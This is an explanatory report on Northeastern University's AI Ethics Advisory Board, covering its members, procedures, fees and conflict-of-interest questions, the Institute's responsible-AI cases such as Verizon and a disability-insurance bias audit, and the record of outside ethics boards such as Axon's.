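# The AI Ethics Advisory Board of Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI

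## What is the Board, and who sits on it?

The AI Ethics Advisory Board is a panel of experts whom organizations can pay for advice on ethical questions about the AI systems they build or use. The Institute for Experiential AI, a research institute at Northeastern University in Boston, launched the Board on July 28, 2022, with 44 members from academia and industry. Companies consult the Board voluntarily and can ignore its recommendations.

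### The Institute and what it sells

Northeastern announced the Institute in October 2019 and committed $50 million to it, according to *Northeastern University launches Institute for Experiential Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an article from the university's news service, Northeastern Global News. Usama Fayyad, formerly Yahoo's first chief data officer, joined in 2020 as its first director. The Institute defines experiential AI as "AI with a human in the loop", meaning that people help the software where it falls short and the software extends what people can do. Much of the work starts when a company brings a problem from its business, often with imperfect data. The researchers then use what they learn in their own research and teaching. By the Institute's count, more than 90 Northeastern faculty members take part, 62 as core members and 31 as affiliates.

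The Institute also sells services, and the Board is one of them. In an October 2023 booklet, the Institute for Experiential AI (2023) listed three "advisory practices": the Board, the Responsible AI Practice, and the AI Solutions Hub, whose data scientists work on clients' data problems. The first two both deal with ethics, but the Responsible AI Practice is a consulting team at the Institute itself. The Institute for Experiential AI's *Responsible AI Practice* (2025), a flyer for prospective clients, lists seven people on the team, among them ethicists, research scientists and a senior AI policy expert. Clients can hire the team to assess how ready they are to manage AI's risks, set up internal rules and procedures, examine a particular product, or train employees. The flyer's final item, "Advisory", covers one-on-one consultations and access to the Board.

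In a second flyer from the same month, the Institute for Experiential AI (2025) advertised the Board as a separate service alongside the Practice. The difference in layout probably means little. Clients need to know that the Practice's advice comes from the Institute's own consultants, while the Board's comes from a few members of a much larger panel, some of whom work for other universities, hospitals or companies.

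The Institute for Experiential AI argues for such a panel largely on grounds of cost. In *AI Ethics Advisory Board*, the page that advertises the service, it warns that AI tools can do large and unforeseen harm, but that an in-house ethics team "can be costly and challenging" to build. A mid-sized insurer that buys software to score claims might need a philosopher, a statistician and a lawyer for a few weeks, and have no work for them for the rest of the year. Enderle (2022) points out in *The Critical Nature of the AI Ethics Advisory Board* that IBM can afford its own ethics board, but most companies lack its resources.

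Canca, the philosopher who co-chaired the Board at its launch, thought companies lacked method as well as staff. She said in Northeastern Global News' *Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board to help chart a responsible future* that AI ethics seemed "mysterious" to many companies, and that they needed help both with answering ethical questions and with finding an organized way to do so. TechTarget reported in *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges* that the US government did not require organizations to have an AI ethics board, essentially leaving them to regulate themselves. Board member Momin Malik told the outlet that the Board was stepping in where "certain governmental things have fallen short".

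### Committee, IRB or hired adviser

An "ethics board" can be a company's internal committee, a body with legal power over research, or a group of consultants. A company gets something quite different from consulting each one.

A company's executives choose the members of its in-house ethics committee, decide which projects they see, and decide whether the committee can stop a product or only comment on it. Two of the Board's future members, the Northeastern philosophers Ronald Sandler and John Basl, wrote a 2019 report with the consulting firm Accenture on how to build such committees. The great advantage of an in-house committee is that insiders can raise a problem while engineers are still designing the product. Its weakness is that management decides how much authority the committee has and can take that authority away.

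An institutional review board, or IRB, gets its authority from law. In the United States, federal rules require an IRB to review certain research on human subjects before it begins, including most federally funded studies and clinical trials of new drugs and medical devices. *A Streamlined & Compliant IRB Review of Artificial Intelligence* (Eto, 2024) quotes the core of the rule: "in order to approve research", the IRB "shall determine" that the study meets a set of conditions. For instance, researchers must have minimized the risks to participants, and the remaining risks must be reasonable given the expected benefits. The IRB can demand changes to a study or stop it by refusing approval. The power to refuse distinguishes an IRB from a consultant, even when the IRB is a private firm that charges for its reviews.

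That power covers only research, though. A bank that starts using a model to score loan applicants is doing business rather than research, so it generally doesn't need an IRB's approval, however many people the model affects. Decisions like this are a large part of what the Board offers to help with.

The Board is a hired adviser, so the client picks the question and decides what to do with the answer, much as it would with outside counsel. The university's launch article called it an "external, objective consultant". Kelly reported in *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance* in August 2022 that organizations pay a consulting fee for the experts' time. The other co-chair at launch, the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, told TechTarget that the Board existed mainly to help clients work out what to ask and find sound answers, and that after that "they're on their own."

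The Board advises companies that choose to apply, and no product needs its approval. A company that has consulted the Board has therefore not passed an inspection. Canca told Northeastern Global News, "This is not a review board or a compliance board." She wanted members to work through a problem with the client and come out with better technology. Her description is more accurate than TechTarget's, which likened the Board to an IRB. The resemblance is procedural, in that organizations submit applications and members with relevant expertise read them. At least one of those members has also run IRBs professionally.

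### The members at launch

TechTarget reported 44 members, while the university and most other outlets said "more than 40". Members were to meet twice a year, and some would take on clients' requests. Kelly described a core group of Northeastern faculty and researchers and practitioners from around the world, and listed Carnegie Mellon, Harvard, MIT, Mayo Clinic, Kaiser Permanente and Honeywell among their home institutions. Baeza-Yates said he and his colleagues had looked for a mix of genders, countries and industries.

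Both co-chairs worked for the Institute. One of them, Cansu Canca, was its ethics lead. She has a doctorate in philosophy, specializing in applied ethics, and had already founded the AI Ethics Lab, which advises people who build and use AI. In *What do Corporations need to Ethically Implement AI?*, Lloyd quotes her as saying that the lab serves corporations and startups, as well as organizations such as police forces and hospitals. She therefore came to the Board with experience of selling ethics advice, which few academic philosophers have.

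Baeza-Yates, the Institute's director of research, had been vice president of research at Yahoo Labs for a decade and had co-written a standard textbook on search technology. His chief worry was discrimination by AI systems. He warned that companies could not always fix it by cleaning up their data, telling Northeastern Global News that "what you are trying to optimize can sometimes be the problem."

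Two members from outside Northeastern spoke publicly about the Board at its launch, and both worked in health care. Tamiko Eto managed research compliance, technology risk, privacy and the IRB at Kaiser Permanente, the American health care provider, so she has experience with legally binding review, which the Board does not provide. The Institute's profile, *Tamiko Eto*, credits her with more than 17 years of protecting research subjects and with checklists that IRBs across the country can use to review AI studies. Her research portfolio at Kaiser covered more than 5 million patients and members, and its AI projects mostly involved tools that help doctors make decisions and federally regulated medical software.

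Malik was a senior data science analyst for AI ethics at Mayo Clinic's Center for Digital Health. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Momin Malik*, he has a master's degree in machine learning and a doctorate in societal computing, both from Carnegie Mellon, and earlier degrees in the history of science and the social science of the internet. Mayo Clinic says he studies how AI models can perform well in testing during development but worse in practice, and part of his work is finding ways to detect this in advance.

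Three more members come from Northeastern's philosophy department. Northeastern University's *John Basl, Ronald Sandler, and Sina Fazelpour Named Experts*, an announcement from the College of Social Sciences and Humanities, reports that all three joined the board. Basl works on moral philosophy and AI ethics, with a focus on practical tools for managing AI systems, and is an associate director of the university's Ethics Institute, according to Northeastern University's *John Basl*. Sandler co-wrote the 2019 report with him. Fazelpour studied electrical and biomedical engineering before earning a doctorate in philosophy, and he now studies justice, diversity and reliability in AI, according to Northeastern University's *Sina Fazelpour*.

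Including the two co-chairs, that makes seven of the more than 40 members. Five of the seven worked at Northeastern, but this is only weak support for TechTarget's judgement that the Board was "essentially an academic group". The sample is small, and it is lopsided because the college had an obvious reason to publicize its own philosophers. Neither the launch coverage nor the Board's page has a full list of members, and the coverage does not name the members from Harvard, MIT, Carnegie Mellon or Honeywell. Without a list, nobody outside the Institute can work out the balance between academics and practitioners, or check how many countries and industries the members represent.

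The Institute often uses the word "independent" in its advertising for the Board. Basl lists himself among the Institute's core AI research faculty in *Affiliations and Projects*, and IAPP's *Sina Fazelpour* describes Fazelpour as a core member too. These two and the co-chairs could only have been independent of the client, not of the Institute, which was selling the advice.

### Changes since 2022

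The Institute's leadership has changed since then. Baeza-Yates was director of research until March 2025, according to his *Brief Curriculum Vitae*, and since September of that year has been a part-time professor at KTH, a technical university in Sweden. Fayyad left the executive director's post in 2025 and is now Northeastern's senior vice provost for AI and data strategy and an adviser to its president, according to the university's *Usama Fayyad*.

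By July 2026 Samuel Scarpino had succeeded him, according to the leadership page in the Institute for Experiential AI's *Our People*. Scarpino had spent a year as vice president of pathogen surveillance at the Rockefeller Foundation before joining the Institute in November 2022 to direct its work on AI and the life sciences. He still directs that work alongside his new role. The leadership page lists Canca as director of the Responsible AI Practice, the consulting team that offers the Board to its clients.

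The Institute was still advertising the service in June 2026, but the Board's page lists no members, chair or co-chair, so it is unclear who chairs the Board today. Baeza-Yates could in principle have kept his seat after he left the Institute, since many members never worked there. Canca may still be co-chair, or may now be sole chair.

The same page advertises "more than 40 multidisciplinary experts", in nearly the same words as the 2022 announcements. That is weak evidence of the Board's present size, because the Institute does not always keep its website current. In April 2026 it still had an old staff list online, with Fayyad as executive director and Baeza-Yates as director of research. In June 2026 its profile of Eto still listed her job at Kaiser Permanente, although she had moved to Mayo Clinic by October 2024 and has since become a consultant at HRP Consulting.

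Eto is also the best sign that the membership has not lapsed. CITI Program, a provider of research ethics courses, hosts her current biography, *Tamiko Eto*, which still lists the Board among her advisory roles. She and Canca also both served on a task force on AI in clinical research, whose members MRCT Center (2025) listed in June 2025.

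## What happens when a company brings the Board a question?

The Institute described the Board's procedure when it launched the service in 2022 and has published little about it since, so the Board may work differently today. On the Board's current page, the Institute offers "on demand" advice tailored to each organization but doesn't explain how a subcommittee works or what it costs. Searches of the public record found no charter, standard client contract, fee scale or conflict-of-interest policy specific to the Board, though the Institute may have such documents and show them only to clients.

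### From request to advice

A company starts by sending the Board a request, which TechTarget described as an application for ethical guidance on its products. In 2022 a company could apparently approach the Board directly. In its February 2025 flyer, the Institute for Experiential AI instead invited companies to book a "strategy session" with the Responsible AI Practice, and called an assessment of the whole organization "often an ideal first step". So a company with one narrow question might talk to the Institute's own consultants before any Board member hears of it.

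The chairs can refuse a request. Kelly reported two grounds for refusal, a conflict of interest or ethical concerns about the request, but the Institute gave no examples. If a hospital asked about a diagnostic tool and the best-qualified member of the Board owned shares in the company that makes it, the chairs could choose someone else, so it is unclear how serious a conflict must be before they refuse the whole case. "Ethical concerns" is even vaguer. It could cover a product that the chairs think nobody should build, or a client that only wants to use the Board's name for publicity.

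If the chairs accept the question, the Board forms a subcommittee of the members whose expertise best fits it. A subcommittee on a bank's loan-scoring model might include a philosopher who works on fairness, a machine learning researcher and someone who knows lending. According to Northeastern Global News, the subcommittee considers the question from every relevant perspective and then resolves the case. Canca wanted it to aim at "truly solving questions, not just 'managing' the question for the client".

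"Resolve" overstates what the subcommittee can do, because the client makes the decision. Baeza-Yates told TechTarget that clients are then "on their own," which suggests that the subcommittee's work ends when it delivers its advice. The Institute has not announced any follow-up visits or any rule requiring clients to explain why they rejected a recommendation.

Kashyap Kompella, an analyst at RPA2AI Research, welcomed the Board in the same article, but argued that a review board works only if it can change how a company designs and deploys a product that breaches responsible AI principles. The Board has no such power unless a client grants it, for instance by promising in advance to delay a launch until the subcommittee is satisfied.

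The full Board's twice-yearly meetings are separate from this casework and were planned for discussing ethical questions about AI. The announced procedure doesn't require clients to wait for a meeting or give the full Board a vote on a subcommittee's advice. The meetings would better suit the Board's wider ambitions. Canca hoped its members would answer general questions about using AI ethically, and TechTarget reported that the Board also hoped governments would base laws on some of its work.

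### The fee

Clients pay a consulting fee, but Kelly did not say how much. Enderle wrote of the need for a "low-cost" ethics board and presented this one as the answer, also without giving a figure. Advice that costs less than a permanent ethics team could still be expensive for a small company.

Later sales material is no more specific about price. Northeastern University's *Partnership overview* (2025), a slide deck for prospective corporate partners, describes the Institute's work with companies as following "a recognizable Fee-for-Service format" but lists no rates. The Institute also started a corporate membership program in July 2023. The Institute for Experiential AI's announcement, *New Membership Program Helps Businesses Unlock the Power of AI* (2023), lists planning workshops, executive briefings and meetings with its responsible AI experts among the benefits. It gives no prices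 and does not mention the Board, so it is unclear whether members would pay extra to consult the Board.

The Institute also has not made public how it divides the money. It may pay subcommittee members by the hour, pay them a flat sum, or keep part of the fee. A client weighing the advice would want to know, since an adviser who hopes for more work from the same company has a reason to be less critical.

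### Conflicts of interest

The Institute advertises the Board's guidance as "conflict-free". The closest thing to a published rule behind that promise is the university's general policy, *Conflict of Interest*. It requires faculty members to certify every year that they comply, and to disclose their financial ties to organizations that sponsor, or might sponsor, their teaching or research. They must make a further disclosure before the university accepts certain deals, such as a research project paid for by a company in which the professor has invested more than $5,000.

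That policy was not written for the Board and covers only full-time Northeastern faculty, so it does not apply to a member who works at Mayo Clinic or Honeywell. Such members may have rules to follow at their own workplaces, but those rules mainly protect the employer. The Board would need its own rule to require an outside member to tell a client about, for example, a consulting contract with the client's main competitor.

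The Institute's own business can also create a conflict of interest, even if no subcommittee member has one. Its AI Solutions Hub builds AI systems for companies, and the 2025 slide deck describes the Institute's responsible AI experts as "integrated across projects". If a hospital bought a scheduling model from the Hub and then asked the Board whether the model treated patients fairly, the Institute would be selling a review of its own work. At launch, both chairs who would have decided whether to accept that request were Institute employees. They could have refused it or staffed the subcommittee entirely with outsiders, but no published rule required either.

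### Confidentiality and publicity

Companies that ask for ethics advice often have to reveal things they would rather keep private, such as an unreleased product or a bad test result. The Institute has not published the confidentiality terms it offers them. The only public statement on the subject is TechTarget's paraphrase of Baeza-Yates, which said that the Board might publicize its recommendations if a technology was risky.

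It is unclear whether Baeza-Yates was describing a firm policy or just thinking aloud. Neither Kelly nor Northeastern Global News mentioned it, and Baeza-Yates has since left the Institute. The article does not explain how risky a technology would have to be, who would decide, or whether the client would first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem.

The university's standard contracts handle confidentiality in two very different ways. In Northeastern University's *Mutual Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2019), a template, each side promises, for three years from the start of the agreement, to protect whatever the other has marked as confidential. The promise extends to the university's consultants, who could include outside Board members. A Board bound by these terms could hardly publish details of a client's unreleased product. It might still be able to publish its own recommendations,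 because the duty covers what the client disclosed rather than what the experts concluded. But the two would be hard to separate. A recommendation such as "Do not use this model on children" reveals little, but the reasons for it could expose the client's data.

Northeastern's contract for company-funded research is much more open. Under the 2025 template, the *Sponsored Research Agreement*, the company sees a planned publication at least 30 days before the researchers submit it and can have its proprietary information removed. The company can also delay publication by up to 30 more days to file for a patent, but it cannot otherwise edit the work or limit its circulation.

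There is no evidence that the Board uses either contract. The research template is an especially doubtful guide because advising a client is not normally research. Northeastern University's *Industry Engagement* (2026), a page for staff who work with companies, directs them to separate templates for work that isn't research.

Whichever terms the Board uses, it faces a trade-off. Nigel Duffy, a machine learning engineer and former AI executive at the accounting firm EY, told TechTarget that some companies might not want to approach an outside board at all. Many companies would prefer to discuss sensitive questions in-house, such as whether an algorithm is biased against a racial group. The chance of publicity gives them another reason to stay away, especially companies with risky products, which most need the advice.

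If the advice is kept completely secret, nobody outside can judge whether it was good or whether the client followed it. A company could ignore everything the subcommittee told it and still truthfully announce that it had consulted the Board. The Board would then have to stay silent or break a confidence. The university's research contract already partly addresses this by barring the company from mentioning Northeastern in its publicity without written approval.

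The Board could also publish summaries with the clients' names removed, or a yearly count of the requests it accepted and refused. Canca's goals seem to require something like this, because she wanted each case to contribute to "the progress of the practice", and other companies cannot learn from unpublished advice.

### The Board against its own members' checklist

Three years before the launch, Sandler and Basl wrote *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2019) with Steven Tiell of Accenture. No AI ethics committee yet had a proven record of working well, so they drew on older models, including IRBs, hospital ethics committees and the committees that oversee animal and stem-cell research. They listed many questions that anyone setting up a committee should settle first, but didn't recommend a particular design.

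Most of the list is for companies building their own committee. But the authors expected smaller organizations to need outside experts, and allowed for external committees that only give advice. The Board fits that description, so it is fair to ask the authors' main questions about it.

| Sandler and Basl's question | What the Institute has made public about the Board |
|---|---|
| Why does the committee exist? | To advise organizations on the ethics of their AI systems and to improve practice generally |
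| What values and principles guide it? | General concerns such as privacy and discrimination, but no written principles |
| Who sits on it? | "More than 40" experts, with no full list |
| Where does it sit? | At the Institute, outside the client's organization |
| What is its purview? | Ethical questions about developing or using AI, unless the chairs refuse the request |
| What authority does it have? | It makes recommendations, which the client can ignore |
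| What must a client submit? | Not found |
| How long does a review take? | "On demand", with no timetable |
| How do members settle disagreements? | Not found |
| Who checks the committee's own work? | Not found |

The Institute has answered the broad questions about purpose and power fairly well. The gaps are mostly in the working rules. Some may not matter much for a consultant, who can agree on a deadline with each client, but the missing principles matter more.

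Sandler and Basl wanted a committee to move from basic values to principles, and then to specific requirements. In their example, a financial company that values fairness might adopt the principle that its systems must not treat people differently because of irrelevant features, such as their names or neighborhoods. That could commit the company to telling applicants which factors decided their case. The Board's public statements go little further than basic values. Canca told Northeastern Global News that the Board was meant to work out "the right thing to do", and other members named privacy, fairness and bias as things to consider.

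This is defensible, since a hospital and a bank have different duties, and Sandler and Basl expected values and standards to vary between organizations. A subcommittee could start from the client's own values, but a client with poor values needs advisers who have their own standard. Sandler and Basl suggested a few standards, such as whether an impartial citizen would judge that the organization had done its due diligence.

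They also sketched a consultation process in which a project that raises significant issues receives an "Ethical Issues Profile", a report on the problems, rather than permission to go ahead. They wanted committees to decide beforehand whether members who disagree can write dissenting reports. If two of the Board's experts thought a hiring tool was acceptable and a third thought it was indefensible, the client would learn more from both views than from a compromise that all three could sign. The Institute has not described what its clients receive.

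The Institute also has not announced any outside check on the Board. Sandler and Basl proposed several, including letting outsiders observe meetings or giving a committee test cases to see how it handles them. Test cases would suit the Board particularly well because they would reveal nothing about real clients.

The public account also doesn't mention the people an AI system affects. In Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers team up with Accenture to offer a road map*, a news story about the 2019 report, Basl listed "members of an affected community" among the people a committee will need, alongside experts in law, ethics and technology. The report itself says only that organizations may "in some cases" want citizen members, who can raise the public's concerns and help guard against bias and conflicts of interest.

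Duffy thought connecting companies with affected communities could be one of the Board's most important roles. The Institute describes the members as experts from academia, industry and government, and mentions no seats for patients, tenants or borrowers. A subcommittee could still interview such people during a case, though the announced procedure does not call for it. These interviews could help because a loan applicant rejected by a bank's model may notice that the rejection letter makes no sense before a lending expert does.

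## Which cases and clients are on public record?

When the Institute launched the Board, the co-chairs described the problems they expected to see. Baeza-Yates told Northeastern Global News that privacy and discrimination were the most common, and pointed to facial recognition and online shopping systems that had profiled people of color. He also warned that a system can be optimized for the wrong target. For example, an insurer might train a model to find the disability claims that will close soonest, hoping to identify people who will recover. But some claims close because people give up on the paperwork, and better data wouldn't help because the model would still be predicting closure instead of recovery.

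Baeza-Yates also discussed self-driving cars. He was sure they would kill fewer people than human drivers do, but some of those killed would be people who had not been in danger before, such as a child who ran faster than the model expected. These examples came from the news and philosophy, and neither co-chair described a case the Board had handled.

### No case in the Board's name

Several web searches found no source that credits a case to the Board by name. The Institute for Experiential AI names no clients on the Board's page. The Board may have worked only for clients who wanted privacy, or it may have had very few clients or none.

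The Institute is much more open about its other work. Its *Resources* page has nine case studies and 33 shorter "business cases", and only three of these 42 entries are mainly about ethics. Those three cover work for Verizon, an insurance company and a financial services firm, and the Institute doesn't credit the Board with any of them.

It is hard to be sure who did what, because the same people ran more than one service. The Institute for Experiential AI's flyer *Ready to Deploy AI Responsibly?* lists both of the Board's original co-chairs, Canca and Baeza-Yates, on the Practice's team. A company could therefore have hired the Practice and worked with them without using the Board. The Practice could also have brought in a few Board members on a job that the Institute later advertised as its own, though no source reports this.

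Some of the Institute's other clients, such as Bangor Savings Bank, are easy to mistake for clients of the Board. The bank's chief risk officer, Andrew Grover, attended Canca's two-day course on responsible AI, according to Northeastern Global News' *Why it's important for business executives to lead the way*. But the course was training, and the Institute's case study of the bank is about using AI to serve customers better.

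The Institute has also built systems that would have made good cases for the Board, including a tool that grades recorded job interviews and a model that adjusts small businesses' credit limits. An analyst told TechTarget that decisions about people's finances are among those that call for an audit. The Institute claims that the interview tool makes hiring fairer, but gives no measurements. It also describes a system that scores and routes injured workers' claims for the insurer MEMIC. It says the project included a "responsible AI assessment" but doesn't identify the assessors, so the Institute may have assessed its own system.

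### Verizon

Verizon is the only client named in the three ethics cases. The Institute credits the work to "our Responsible AI leaders", which suggests that the Practice did it, but Baeza-Yates credited the Institute as a whole.

According to another version of the Institute for Experiential AI's *Resources* page, the work included a roadmap for responsible AI, a framework for assessing the risks of AI systems, and metrics for evaluating models. Baeza-Yates said at an industry summit in Oakland that the risk framework included a method for monitoring fairness, Northeastern Global News reported.

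Monitoring means repeating the test after a system goes into use. Wael Mahmoud, who worked on machine learning for trust and safety at Airbnb, said at the same summit that one test isn't enough because populations change, so a constraint that keeps a system fair today may not work in a few years. For example, Verizon has models that predict which customers are likely to leave. A model like that could work equally well for older and younger customers at first, then get worse for one group as people change how they use their phones.

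The Institute has not openly published how the method works. Readers must submit their contact details to get the full case study, according to the Institute's *Verizon Communications* page. The open summaries leave out which definition of fairness Verizon adopted, how large a gap between groups would count as a problem, and whether the monitoring has ever found such a gap. Baeza-Yates cautioned that the tool's impact would depend on who used it and whether they got enough support.

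Some evidence comes from outside the university. VentureBeat's *Verizon exec reveals responsible AI strategy amid Wild West landscape*, apparently from mid-2024, reports that Verizon had published its responsible AI roadmap that year in a white paper with Northeastern. The two had been in contact since at least October 2023, when, according to the Institute for Experiential AI's program, Verizon's Xuning (Mike) Tang was on a conference panel with Canca and Baeza-Yates.

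Michael Raj, a Verizon vice president, told VentureBeat's audience that the company required its data scientists to register their AI models with a central team for a security review. Verizon had also moved all its AI governance into one organization, whose responsible AI unit was growing. Verizon's *2024 ESG Report* describes using "industry-accepted metrics" to check that AI systems are accurate and reliable, and measures to address unlawful or unintended bias. These steps fit the advice the Institute says it gives. But Verizon might have taken them without Northeastern, and in his reported remarks Raj doesn't credit the university with any particular change.

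### Auditing a disability insurer's model

The second case is a bias audit for an insurance company that the Institute doesn't name. The company had an AI system for predicting how claims would resolve for long-term disability insurance, which replaces part of the income of people too ill or injured to work. The Institute credits the audit to itself as a whole, but the Practice probably did the work, since its flyer lists bias audits separately from advice from the Board.

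The Institute also names an insurance client, FullscopeRMS, for which it built a claims-processing tool. None of the sources found links the company or its tool to the audit.

The auditors interviewed stakeholders, analyzed the data, and tested whether the model was fair to groups and individuals, considering both demographic and socio-economic factors. The Institute gives no more detail, but interviews can show how staff use a prediction, which affects how much harm a mistake could do. If a case manager only uses it to decide which file to open first, a mistake may delay the claim by a few days, but a claimant could lose their income if a mistaken prediction leads the insurer to question whether they are still disabled.

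The data need checking even if the insurer never gave the model anyone's race or sex. *Trustworthy AI in insurance* (2025) points out that removing sensitive attributes doesn't eliminate bias. A model can often pick up much of the same information from a person's job or address.

An auditor also has to decide which outcomes to compare. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Navigating Risk and Fairness in P&C Insurance with Algorithmic Auditing* reports that Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, looks at approval rates and the length of the initial claim in disability insurance. She also described a student lending audit that found a racial gap in interest rates and led to a negotiation over whether a student's major or college ranking was a legitimate reason to charge more. An insurer could have the same argument about occupation. A roofer with a bad back may take longer to return to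 work than an accountant, but using occupation could put poorer claimants at a disadvantage.

### Two kinds of fairness

Group fairness means a system treats groups of people equally by some chosen measure, such as how often it makes a given prediction or is wrong. Individual fairness means it treats similar people similarly. The Institute's auditors tested for both, and a model can pass one test while failing the other.

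The figures below are invented. They show a model that predicts whether a disability claim will end within a year, tested on 100 higher-paid and 100 lower-paid claimants.

| Invented example | Higher-paid | Lower-paid |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 100 | 100 |
| Claims the model predicted would end within a year | 50 | 50 |
| Claims that did end within a year | 60 | 40 |
| Claims that lasted longer than a year | 40 | 60 |
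| Longer claims that the model wrongly predicted would end | 4 | 18 |

The model predicts an early end for half of each group, so it looks fair to an auditor who compares only the predictions. But among people whose claims lasted longer than a year, the model was wrong about 10% of higher-paid claimants (4 of 40) and 30% of lower-paid ones (18 of 60). If the insurer presses people to go back to work when the model predicts an early end, lower-paid people who are still disabled are three times as likely to be pressed as higher-paid people who are still disabled.

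The insurer can't solve this just by building a more accurate model. Even a perfect model would predict an early end for 60 of the higher-paid claimants and 40 of the lower-paid ones, so it would fail the test of equal predictions while making no errors in either group. Someone has to decide which measure matters more for this use.

Canca told Lloyd that many client companies bring in a model and ask, "Is this fair?", even though definitions of fairness conflict with each other. She thinks a company's claim to have optimized for fairness is meaningless until the company chooses a definition, and that the right definition changes from project to project.

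A check for individual fairness compares how the model treats similar people. For example, two hypothetical claimants might have the same age, back injury, job and medical outlook, but the model gives one a 70% chance of returning to work within a year and the other 40%, only because they live in different neighborhoods. If another pair of claimants has the opposite gap, the two gaps can cancel out in the group averages, and a test of group fairness would miss both. The hard part is deciding who counts as similar. A roofer and an accountant with the same injury may heal at the same rate but be able to work again at different times.

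The Institute has not published which measures its auditors chose or what they found. It reports only that they recommended ways to reduce bias, ongoing monitoring, and a framework for governing the company's AI and data. The auditors may have found some bias, since they recommended ways to reduce it, but consultants might give the same advice about a model that had passed. It is also unclear whether the insurer changed the model or whether any claimant benefited as a result.

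### A financial firm's own ethics board

The financial services firm, also unnamed, hired the Institute for Experiential AI for six months. The Institute again credits the work to itself as a whole. Its experts held regular sessions with executives on assessing ethical risks, managing data, reducing bias and making AI decisions explainable. They also helped design "a scalable framework for an external Ethics Advisory Board".

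That name is confusingly close to the Board's own. The firm probably wanted a new panel of outsiders to advise it, since nobody would need to design a board the Institute had been selling since 2022. The Institute might have offered its own Board as a model, but it doesn't say so.

Such a framework would have to settle many practical matters, including how long members serve and which employees must consult them, both questions in Northeastern University's 2019 guide by Sandler, Basl and Tiell. The Institute hasn't published the firm's answers or reported whether the firm ever set up the board. It claims the engagement helped the firm put its responsible AI principles into practice, but gives no example of a decision that changed as a result.

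The Institute wrote all three accounts to advertise its services. That is no reason to doubt that the work took place, and VentureBeat's report is evidence that it did for Verizon. But a consultancy has little reason to publish cases in which clients ignored its advice, so three successes are weak evidence of how such work usually goes.

### Puzzle-solving in Ethics

The Practice's general approach is better documented than its cases. According to Northeastern University's profile of Canca, she developed the Puzzle-solving in Ethics (PiE) model at her AI Ethics Lab in 2018, and it is now the basis of the Institute's responsible AI framework.

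AI Ethics Lab's *The PiE Model* presents the model as a move from "ethics policing", in which reviewers approve or reject a project, to "ethics integration", in which ethicists work with engineers and experts in the field at every stage, from early research to updates of a finished product. In *PiE Model*, the abstract of a talk at Louisiana State University, Canca (2021) complained that organizations often fall back on the compliance model of research ethics. This helps explain why she insisted that the Board was not a review board.

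She calls ethical questions puzzles because people often don't know the right decision and have to work it out. The model also gives ethical opportunities as much weight as risks. An ethicist working on the disability model would ask both whether it wrongs anyone and whether the insurer could use it to find people who would recover sooner with more help. Canca told Lloyd that the answer then has to become "a design action". For instance, if the insurer decides that neighborhood shouldn't affect a prediction, its engineers have to change the model and test whether the change worked.

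The lab divides the work into four parts:

- a roadmap, which assesses how ready the organization is and plans what it needs
- a strategy, which sets up rules and procedures for ethical problems that keep coming back
- an analysis, which looks for the ethical puzzles in one product or project and tries to solve them
- training, so that employees can spot problems and deal with them first

The three engagements fit this scheme reasonably well. Verizon got a roadmap, the disability insurer got an analysis, and the financial firm got help with strategy. The lab's account lacks a worked case. It explains who should discuss an ethical question and when, but not how to choose between two conflicting definitions of fairness. It also offers no evidence that products turn out better than under ordinary review.

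The Practice sells much the same four services, plus access to the Board. The Board advises on demand, which fits awkwardly with a model in which ethicists take part throughout a project. A subcommittee could do that only if the client consulted it early and kept coming back.

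## Do outside ethics boards change what companies do?

Outside ethics boards sometimes change what companies do, but a company can reverse the change later. Axon, the maker of the Taser stun gun, kept facial recognition off its police body cameras in 2019 on the advice of its ethics board. In December 2025 a Canadian police force began testing the technology on Axon cameras. Searches found no study that measures how often companies act on outside ethics advice, so the best evidence comes from the histories of a few boards and from tests of paid reviewers in other fields.

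### What commentators made of the Board

Kashyap Kompella, the analyst who thought a review board needed power over products, still welcomed this one because only large organizations tended to have an AI ethics board. He told TechTarget that Northeastern's could "help democratize access to AI ethics expertise". Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that an outside board serving several companies could build expertise and benefit from economies of scale. They were writing about companies that develop the most advanced AI, but the argument is even stronger for a small lender that faces a hard ethical question once a year.

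Enderle cared more about pressure from managers. He had worked as an internal auditor and once refused to create false records. He thought an ethics board without protection would be "more form than substance". A Northeastern philosopher can be blunter than a client's employee because she doesn't need the client's chief executive to approve her promotion, but the Institute may still want another contract from the client.

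Enderle also gave companies a selfish reason to hire the Board. If a company followed the Board's advice and its AI still caused harm, the advice would help show that the harm was accidental. He wrote that penalties are typically more than ten times higher for deliberate wrongdoing, but cited no source. The same advice could hurt a company that ignored it by showing that managers knew about the problem.

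Both men were reacting to the launch, so they were judging the idea rather than any work the Board had done. The doubts in TechTarget's article were also about the idea.

A client could give the Board the power over products that Kompella wanted. Schuett and colleagues say a contract can make an outside board's decisions binding, for instance by setting a financial penalty for ignoring them. The company could still pay the penalty and go ahead. They expected many companies to oppose such a powerful board. In 2023 the only board they knew of with binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

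Nigel Duffy, the former EY executive, said that the people who use AI in the business and the compliance staff often "don't have the right skill set to talk to each other". The Board's mix of disciplines could help if the client sends both groups to the meetings.

His other points are that companies are reluctant to share sensitive matters and that links to affected communities are valuable. These are harder to judge because the Institute has not published the Board's confidentiality terms or a full list of its members.

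Alan Pelz-Sharpe, the founder of the analyst firm Deep Analysis, thought many systems need no audit. He said software that reads a number from a form typically holds no bias, but a system that makes decisions about someone's finances, health or freedom needs an audit. This is a sensible way to set priorities, though it may understate the risk from form-reading software, which could delay certain people's benefits if it often misreads their handwriting. The Board's stated scope is much wider and covers any ethical question about developing or using AI, so the client has to judge which systems are worth the fee.

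Pelz-Sharpe also pointed out that few AI systems are designed to behave unethically, and that it is hard to tell whether one does until it is in use. But systems that have run for years are hard to audit, so a client may need to consult its advisers before launch and again soon after.

### Axon and Google

Axon's board is the better test of influence because it worked for several years and its members published an account of what happened. They were academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. According to Schuett and colleagues, the board had two official meetings a year, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every meeting they attended.

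In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the resigning members credited themselves with influencing Axon's decisions to leave facial recognition out of its products, withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, and promote laws on license plate readers. They also wrote that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice.

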